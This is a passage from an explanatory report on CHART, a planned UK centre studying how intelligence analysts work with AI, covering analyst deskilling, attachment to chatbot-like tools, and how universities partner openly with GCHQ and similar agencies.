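None of these studies involved security staff. Celia Chen, who holds a UK intelligence community research fellowship, is conducting in-depth interviews with cybersecurity professionals who work in US national laboratories, large technology companies, finance and critical infrastructure protection. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *How AI tools shape expertise in cybersecurity professionals* describes the project but reports no findings.

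Chen asks which AI tools people use, how the tools have changed their daily work, and when they trust or override a recommendation. She also asks how they keep up their skills as they move from doing analysis to overseeing automated output. The project starts from the idea that experts develop intuition by working directly on difficult problems, and that AI may take over the routine work that used to provide this training.

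Interviews are a good way to learn which routine tasks taught people the most. They can't measure how much skill anyone has lost, because people may not realise what they no longer notice. CHART could add a test in which similar professionals work without AI on a network log containing a hidden intrusion, then compare their results with their accounts of their own skills.

In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters, especially junior ones, seemed afraid of doing parts of the job themselves or believed they couldn't, while others had used ChatGPT to learn on the job. AI might have either effect on junior analysts, depending on whether they ask it to explain a case or to finish it.

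### Working with human-like tools

CHART's workforce priority also covers the effects of working for long periods with tools that resemble people. Users may become attached to such a tool or treat it as a colleague, even if they know it is not human. In experiments in the 1990s, the American researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people rated a computer more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they used a different one. An agency that collects analysts' feedback on an AI assistant through the assistant itself might therefore get kinder answers than it would on a paper form.

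The largest relevant trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different conversation topics. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so keeping to work topics may not prevent emotional dependence.

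The researchers didn't control how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Four weeks is also short compared with a career, and the trial didn't test whether attachment affected anyone's judgement at work.

Intelligence staff might be more exposed than most, because they can't discuss secret work with friends or family. An assistant approved for classified material could be one of their few outlets for talking through a case. This would matter to the agency if an analyst became reluctant to report the tool's faults, or kept trusting it after the supplier had replaced the model but kept its name and voice.

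Calling the tool a colleague can also confuse people about who is responsible. A human linguist can defend a translation in a meeting and lose standing if it was careless, but when software does the translation, the analyst has to answer for its mistakes.

### How people might keep their skills

After the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI, The Decoder reported. Bainbridge had similarly suggested in 1983 that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The idea is sensible, but the Polish doctors still performed 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47 per cent, without the software after it arrived. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

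Practice might work better with feedback, for example on closed cases with known outcomes. An agency would probably also have to switch the AI off during practice sessions, since telling people not to use it may not be enough. In two of Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Earlier experiments found that having people answer before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance, but there is little direct evidence that it preserves skill. The logic-puzzle results make this plausible, because people who did more of their own reasoning performed better later. Budzyń and colleagues suggested testing such methods on doctors.

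Better evidence supports tutoring modes, in which an AI gives hints and explanations before answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they no longer had it. A version designed as a tutor partly avoided this harm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites another trial, by Kestin and colleagues, in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class.

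Both trials took place in education, where someone already knows the right answer. If nobody knows whether a foreign company has shipped missile parts, a tutor can't give an analyst reliable hints about it. Tutoring would therefore suit training on closed cases better than live work.

Redesigning junior jobs has the least evidence behind it, although it may matter most in the long run. If a junior analyst spent one day a week reading original messages without AI, at five minutes each, she would read 90 a week, or about 4,000 a year. A predecessor who did little else would have read about 20,000 a year. The agency would give up a fifth of her working time, and it can't know whether 4,000 is enough.

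In medicine, a study cited by Pedersen and colleagues estimated that trainees need 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to become adequate at finding adenomas. An intelligence agency could estimate how much practice its own trainees need by testing them every few months and seeing when they stop improving.

### Which skills can an agency give up?

Some skills are worth giving up for a better tool. Few people regret that clerks no longer add up long columns of figures by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) weighs the evidence of deskilling from AI against a large body of contrary evidence from research on earlier technologies.

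Even the Polish doctors' patients might have gained overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If using AI raises that share by eight points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off, patients benefit on average as long as doctors use it in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. However, Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from such software and stopped using it.

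An average also doesn't show when the losses occur. An agency's AI might work on 360 days of the year and fail on the five when a hostile state is attacking its systems. The agency could tolerate badly formatted reports for a week, but it would need people who could do the most urgent work by hand, such as reading intercepted messages about the attack.

Even if an AI never breaks down, people need skills every day to notice its mistakes. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that a biased system could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. A supervisor needs some knowledge of the language to notice a mistranslation, and a sense of how real messages read to notice a planted one.

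Skills also differ in how long they take to rebuild. A capable analyst could relearn a search tool in a few days, but a new linguist might need years to learn to read slang in intercepted messages. The agency should therefore be most careful with skills that are needed urgently in a crisis, necessary for checking the AI, or slow to rebuild. Making slides meets none of these criteria, while languages and judging whether a source is lying meet all three.

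Not everyone has to keep every skill. A few linguists who work on original messages all week may protect an agency better than 200 analysts who each practise for half an hour. But the linguists could not check everything the analysts read, so the analysts would still need to recognise when to ask for help.

An agency can tell whether its staff are losing a skill only if it has something to compare them with. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as people making worse decisions without AI, after a period of using it, than they would have made had they never used it. GCHQ could estimate this by giving AI tools to a random half of a new intake for their first six months, then testing all the recruits on closed cases without AI. It would have to do this soon, because once every recruit has used AI throughout school and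 university, there will be no comparison group left.

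## Can universities study these questions openly with an intelligence agency?

GCHQ could test whether AI weakens its recruits' skills, but people outside government might never see the results. Universities can openly study how analysts work with AI as long as the analysts use public material, and American researchers have published one such experiment. Publishing how analysts perform on real cases is much harder.

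Academic research depends on researchers publishing their methods and data so that people with no stake in the result can look for mistakes or repeat the work. In this field, the most relevant users, data and failures are secret. If GCHQ described how a translation model had misled one of its analysts, it might reveal whose messages it reads and show other targets how to mislead its analysts.

### What secrecy costs

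The simplest way around the problem is to give people a stand-in task that uses public or invented material. Anyone can then read the results, but they may not apply to real intelligence work. A salesman writes differently when he suspects that someone is reading his messages, so a filter that finds 90 per cent of the relevant messages in a public collection may find far fewer in GCHQ's. The agency could repeat the test on classified messages and publish only whether the results agreed, though outsiders would have to take its word for that.

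Researchers with security clearance can study the agency's real work. They can read the original messages and ask an analyst why she dismissed a warning. But few people can read their findings, and even fewer can repeat the study. Clearance rules also exclude many good researchers, especially in a field as international as AI.

Universities may instead let the agency review research before publication. This risks censorship, and it can distort the published record even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose researchers complete 20 studies of AI tools, and the tools help analysts in ten and make their work worse in the other ten. The agency clears nine of the favourable studies but only four of the unfavourable ones, because the other six describe weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Readers would find that the tools helped in nine of the 13 published studies, or 69 per cent, although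 they helped in only half of all the studies.

Public registration would reduce this problem. If researchers listed each study's question and method before starting, readers could see that seven of the 20 were missing. The agency would have to accept that even a list of questions reveals something about its interests.

### An open experiment with real analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well 32 US intelligence analysts could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Gerstner works for the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used images from earlier academic work, so the test itself used no secret material.

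Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute lesson on typical flaws such as malformed hands and waxy skin, then judged another 40. Half saw set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, while the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The researchers reported that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, mainly by helping analysts recognise real photographs as real.

The figures in their own results imply a smaller gain. The table shows the average accuracy on each set.

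| Image set | Before the lesson (%) | After the lesson (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 78 |
| B | 68 | 73 |

Trained analysts did 5 or 6 points better than untrained ones on the same images. Analysts who saw set B before set A improved from 68 to 78 per cent, a gain of 10 points, while those who saw set A first went from 72 to 73, a gain of one. Kamali and colleagues treated the 9-point difference between these gains as the effect of training. But both groups were trained, and their gains differed because set A was easier.

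The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones, which reverses the paper's conclusion about where the training helped. A separate analysis in the paper avoids this problem and still shows that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The study had no group without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

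Anyone can redo this arithmetic because the researchers published their figures. A similar mistake in a classified report might go uncorrected for years, since few people could read it.

The experiment also shows why it's useful to test real analysts. Before the lesson, they did no better than members of the public, who had scored about 75 per cent on the larger collection that the images came from. The public would have been a reasonable substitute for analysts on this task, but nobody could have known that without testing analysts.

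### The American laboratory

Kamali and colleagues recruited their analysts through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS) at North Carolina State University, the closest existing equivalent to CHART. The NSA created LAS in 2013 with a $60.75 million grant, which eCampus News (2013) described as the largest sponsored research contract in the university's history. People need a security clearance to enter the laboratory, but academics can do unclassified research for it elsewhere.

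NC State's *Information Network*, an older description of the laboratory, describes about 50 federal employees working on the campus, most of them from the NSA. The laboratory ran about 40 projects a year and tried to match academics with topics that suited their research. It has since widened its membership, and for 2026 it chose 22 academics from 16 institutions, along with five industry organisations, according to GW Engineering's *Professor Robert Pless Named LAS Collaborator for Third Consecutive Year* (2026). Human-machine teaming was one of its themes in 2025.

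NC State's *Sci and Spy* recounts that academics and intelligence staff had trouble working together at first. In early meetings, the intelligence staff sat quietly at the edge of the room because they wanted to learn before speaking, and the academics thought the staff might be monitoring them. The partners solved the problem by explaining what they were doing. A similar misunderstanding could easily arise at CHART, where psychologists may be observing analysts who worry that their managers will see the results.

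At the laboratory's 2026 summer conference, 27 people from government, industry and universities spent eight weeks building AI tools for analysts. Most of the outside participants had no clearance, so they worked with stand-in data such as public complaints to New York City and half a million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. One team wrote its own conversations in several languages and recorded them in restaurants, in a moving car and on a windy day. According to NC State's *AI Research for National Security*, the team raised the success rate for transcription from 68 to 80 per cent by combining several models and giving one of them background on the topic.

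That result may not carry over to intercepted calls. The team knew what its speakers had said because it had written the scripts, whereas an analyst may be listening to strangers who use code words. The tools also have to run on classified networks, which have less computing power and fewer connections than a university's. When the university described the summer's tools, laboratory staff were still working with government colleagues to deploy them.

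There is some evidence that intelligence agencies have used the laboratory's research. By 2019 the laboratory had won two National Intelligence Awards for contributions to the agencies' work, according to a university account of research by Vogel and Tyler (2019). The account doesn't identify the winning work, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

Vogel and Tyler compared the laboratory with four other American intelligence partnerships. They found all five valuable, but secrecy between institutions and a lack of trust had limited what they achieved. Such partnerships were especially vulnerable to budget cuts, and the more disciplines they combined, the less likely they were to survive. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the laboratory had supported much of the research. Still, the finding is a warning for CHART, which plans to combine computer science with several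 social sciences, although the American laboratory also combines many disciplines and has lasted 13 years.

### British partnerships

GCHQ has worked with university mathematicians since 2005 through the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, which has premises in Manchester. Its fellows spend half their time on classified problems for GCHQ and half on research of their own choice, which they can publish as usual. Under the terms in the institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships* (2025), fellows must pass Developed Vetting, a demanding form of security clearance, and accept limits on travel to some countries. They can't discuss their classified work elsewhere, even in general terms, without GCHQ's explicit permission, and they may lose their jobs if they lose their clearance.

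This division suits mathematics better than it would suit CHART, because a fellow can work on secret codes and still publish unrelated theorems about prime numbers. A psychologist at CHART might study the same question in both her classified and her open research. If her classified work showed that a common way of displaying confidence misled analysts, she could hardly publish an experiment recommending it, and she might not be allowed to explain why.

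The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST) gives researchers more distance from their sponsors. It opened in 2015 to bring social science to the work of the security and intelligence agencies. The agencies fund it, but the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, commissioned it and administers the money. Solent University put the agencies' contribution at £7.23 million over five years, with another £2.9 million from the universities that run the centre. According to UKRI, the UK's national research funding body, the agencies and the Home Office provided a further £5.3 million for the period to 2023.

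CREST's 2021 call for proposals was open to researchers in the UK and overseas, which would be difficult for a centre that gave everyone access to secrets. The table compares these arrangements with the University of Manchester's human-AI fellowships, advertised in August 2026, which may or may not be part of CHART.

| Partnership | Who chooses the questions | Who can take part | What they can publish |
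|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory for Analytic Sciences | Academics and government staff together | Cleared staff, and outside researchers with or without clearance | Unclassified work |
| Heilbronn Institute | GCHQ for half the time, fellows for the other half | UK residents with British nationality and clearance | Fellows' own research |
| CREST | CREST sets topics and researchers propose projects | Researchers from the UK and overseas | Independent research for the public and the agencies |
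| Manchester fellowships | Fellows, with changes to fit government priorities | Researchers eligible for clearance | Unclassified work that the sponsor approves |

The Manchester fellowships give the sponsor more influence over publishable work than Heilbronn does. CHART could choose looser rules.

The UK intelligence community fellowships support early-career researchers who do unclassified work on subjects of interest to the agencies. The scheme supports Celia Chen's interviews with cybersecurity professionals. She can publish her findings because the people she interviews work outside GCHQ, but the agency will have to judge whether its own staff are similar.

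The government's Laboratory for AI Security Research has a more commercial purpose. Its partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable on resilience and commercial potential* (2025) calls GCHQ a key strategic partner and describes a discussion about how to get more organisations to buy secure AI. Bringing products to market could therefore matter as much to the laboratory as publishing papers.

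These partnerships' sizes are easier to compare than their results. Heilbronn has had more than 200 members since 2005, and CREST had brought together 140 researchers from 35 institutions and small companies by the time of its second grant. The American laboratory funded about 90 research grants in its first year, according to Technician, the student newspaper at NC State. These numbers don't measure how often the research was right or whether it led an analyst to change anything.

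The open reports by Babuta and colleagues and by Janjeva and colleagues had a more visible effect, since both influenced official documents. It is not publicly known whether they changed analysts' daily work.

### Staff on both sides

Manchester and the intelligence community also share senior staff. Danielle George, a professor of radio frequency engineering at the University of Manchester, became the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security in April 2025. She is on secondment for three years and still works for the university one day a week, according to the University of Manchester's *Professor Dan George to take up GCHQ role* (2025). Her work there is on flexible and online learning.

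Gaven Smith moved in the other direction. He was GCHQ's chief technology officer for seven years, until late 2023, and is now a professor of cyber security at Manchester, according to SXSW London's *Gaven Smith*. No public document shows that either of them helped create CHART.

People who have worked in both universities and intelligence agencies can save a project from obvious mistakes. Smith would know whether GCHQ could realistically install an experimental tool on a secure network, while a psychologist might not find out until a year into her research. In a 2026 lecture, George argued that security research needs strong links between government and universities, as SoS-VO's *GCHQ Chief Scientific Adviser Highlights the Critical Role of Science* reports.

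Such links can also create conflicts of interest. If CHART evaluated a system that GCHQ had developed under Smith, he should not help decide whether to publish the results. George's official role is to give independent scientific advice on national security, which would be harder if ministers asked her whether CHART deserved more money. The university could deal with both cases by publishing a register of interests and keeping George and Smith out of those decisions. Neither case is evidence that George or Smith has acted improperly.

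### The Alan Turing Institute

A government can redirect a research institute without interfering in any single paper. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Alan Turing Institute, CHART's national research partner, to concentrate on defence and national security. He also called for new leadership and said the institute's funding could be reviewed.

Staff at the institute had already protested about their leaders' decisions in 2024, during a restructuring that closed projects and put jobs at risk. In August 2025 a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission about how the institute was run, and warned that it could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation the next month.

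George Williamson, who had run the government unit that builds gadgets for the spy agencies, took over the Alan Turing Institute in 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, he said the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", which includes protecting critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation. The institute's *Vacancy Search Results* for October 2026 also list the environment, sustainability and fundamental AI research among its missions.

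Williamson wants Britain to have some AI that no foreign government or company can switch off. In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. A long CHART study of analysts using an American model would have to stop if the model became unavailable. Researchers could also examine the inside of a British model more freely, though one small enough for the institute to afford might not behave like the frontier models that GCHQ uses.

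A week after CHART's launch, a midterm review found that the Alan Turing Institute was making "positive progress" towards better value for taxpayers' money (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026). That is good news for CHART, which needs a stable partner, but an institute can give its funder better value and still have less freedom to choose what it studies.

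In 2024 the institute published a report by Hughes and colleagues that GCHQ had helped to commission. It described an exercise in which an official struggled to make a decision based on AI, and GCHQ's director still co-signed the foreword. An agency can therefore sponsor research and let the researchers publish mildly embarrassing findings. But the exercise was fictional, so it could not show how a real GCHQ system fails.

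### Should universities take part?

Supporters of these partnerships argue that research done without the agencies' involvement often fails to meet their needs. According to the University of Bath, CREST was founded partly because many researchers had not fully understood the constraints on the agencies. A university team might spend two years developing a tool that needs an internet connection before learning that analysts can't use one. Working together from the start would prevent that, and it also gives the agency critics who don't depend on it for promotion.

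The objection about academic freedom is that universities may come to depend on GCHQ for funding and access. A researcher who needs GCHQ's analysts for her next experiment has a reason to soften her criticism of the last one, even if nobody asks her to. The experience of cryptographers is somewhat reassuring. In 2012 GCHQ recognised the University of Bristol as a centre of excellence in cyber security. A year later, Nigel Smart, a Bristol professor, co-signed a letter demanding to know which security systems intelligence agencies had weakened. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor who refused to join such schemes, praised him for protesting, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol University working with the surveillance state* (2017).

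But Smart also told the newspaper that his group did no projects for GCHQ. A CHART fellow whose sponsor approved her topic and papers would be less free to protest. Paying researchers through a public funder, as CREST does, would help, and so would contracts that continued after an unwelcome result.

A partnership can also narrow the questions researchers study, even if it suppresses no findings. Officials might support research on how to help an analyst check 1,090 flagged messages, but not on whether GCHQ should hold a million messages. Other academics would remain free to study the second question, but they would lack the access that CHART's researchers may have. The centre could reserve part of its budget for projects that the universities choose without GCHQ.

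Some critics object mainly to what the agency will do with the research. In 2016 journalists published a leaked 2011 document from the Heilbronn Institute about techniques for searching the huge volumes of data that GCHQ collects. Its introduction described plans to expand the institute's research from pure mathematics into data mining. CHART has a similar problem, because a method that helps analysts find relevant messages also makes it easier to search everyone's messages.

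Supporters can answer that GCHQ already uses AI, and that its mistakes harm innocent people, such as the travellers whom officers stopped because of an unreliable method of finding suspects. Better research might prevent some of those mistakes. This argument should persuade people who accept the surveillance but worry about its errors. People who think the agency should not collect the data at all will still object, and experiments on human-AI teams can't settle that disagreement.

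Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, told The Bristol Cable that departments should discuss such partnerships openly and consider the ethics before approving them. He said ethical approval is routine in medicine and psychology. CHART's experiments on people will presumably need it too. Ethics committees mainly protect participants, so they would ask whether an analyst felt free to refuse when her employer was a partner in the study, but they might not consider the people whose messages she would later search with the tool.

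Some secrecy also protects the research. On 30 September 2026, MI5 warned British universities that working with the China General Technology Research Institute, a research funder it linked to Chinese intelligence, could have criminal consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert* (2026). A hostile agency would probably value a study showing which false messages British analysts tend to believe. CHART could, for example, publish a finding that analysts check fewer sources when they are short of time, but withhold the wording that fooled them most often.

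Nobody outside the partnership appears to have published a reaction to CHART by 5 December 2026. Telecompaper repeated the announcement without comment. Opposition may still come. North Carolina State University delayed announcing its own laboratory because of the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, according to Woodie (2013). For now, critics have little to examine, because the partners have not said who will decide what CHART can publish.
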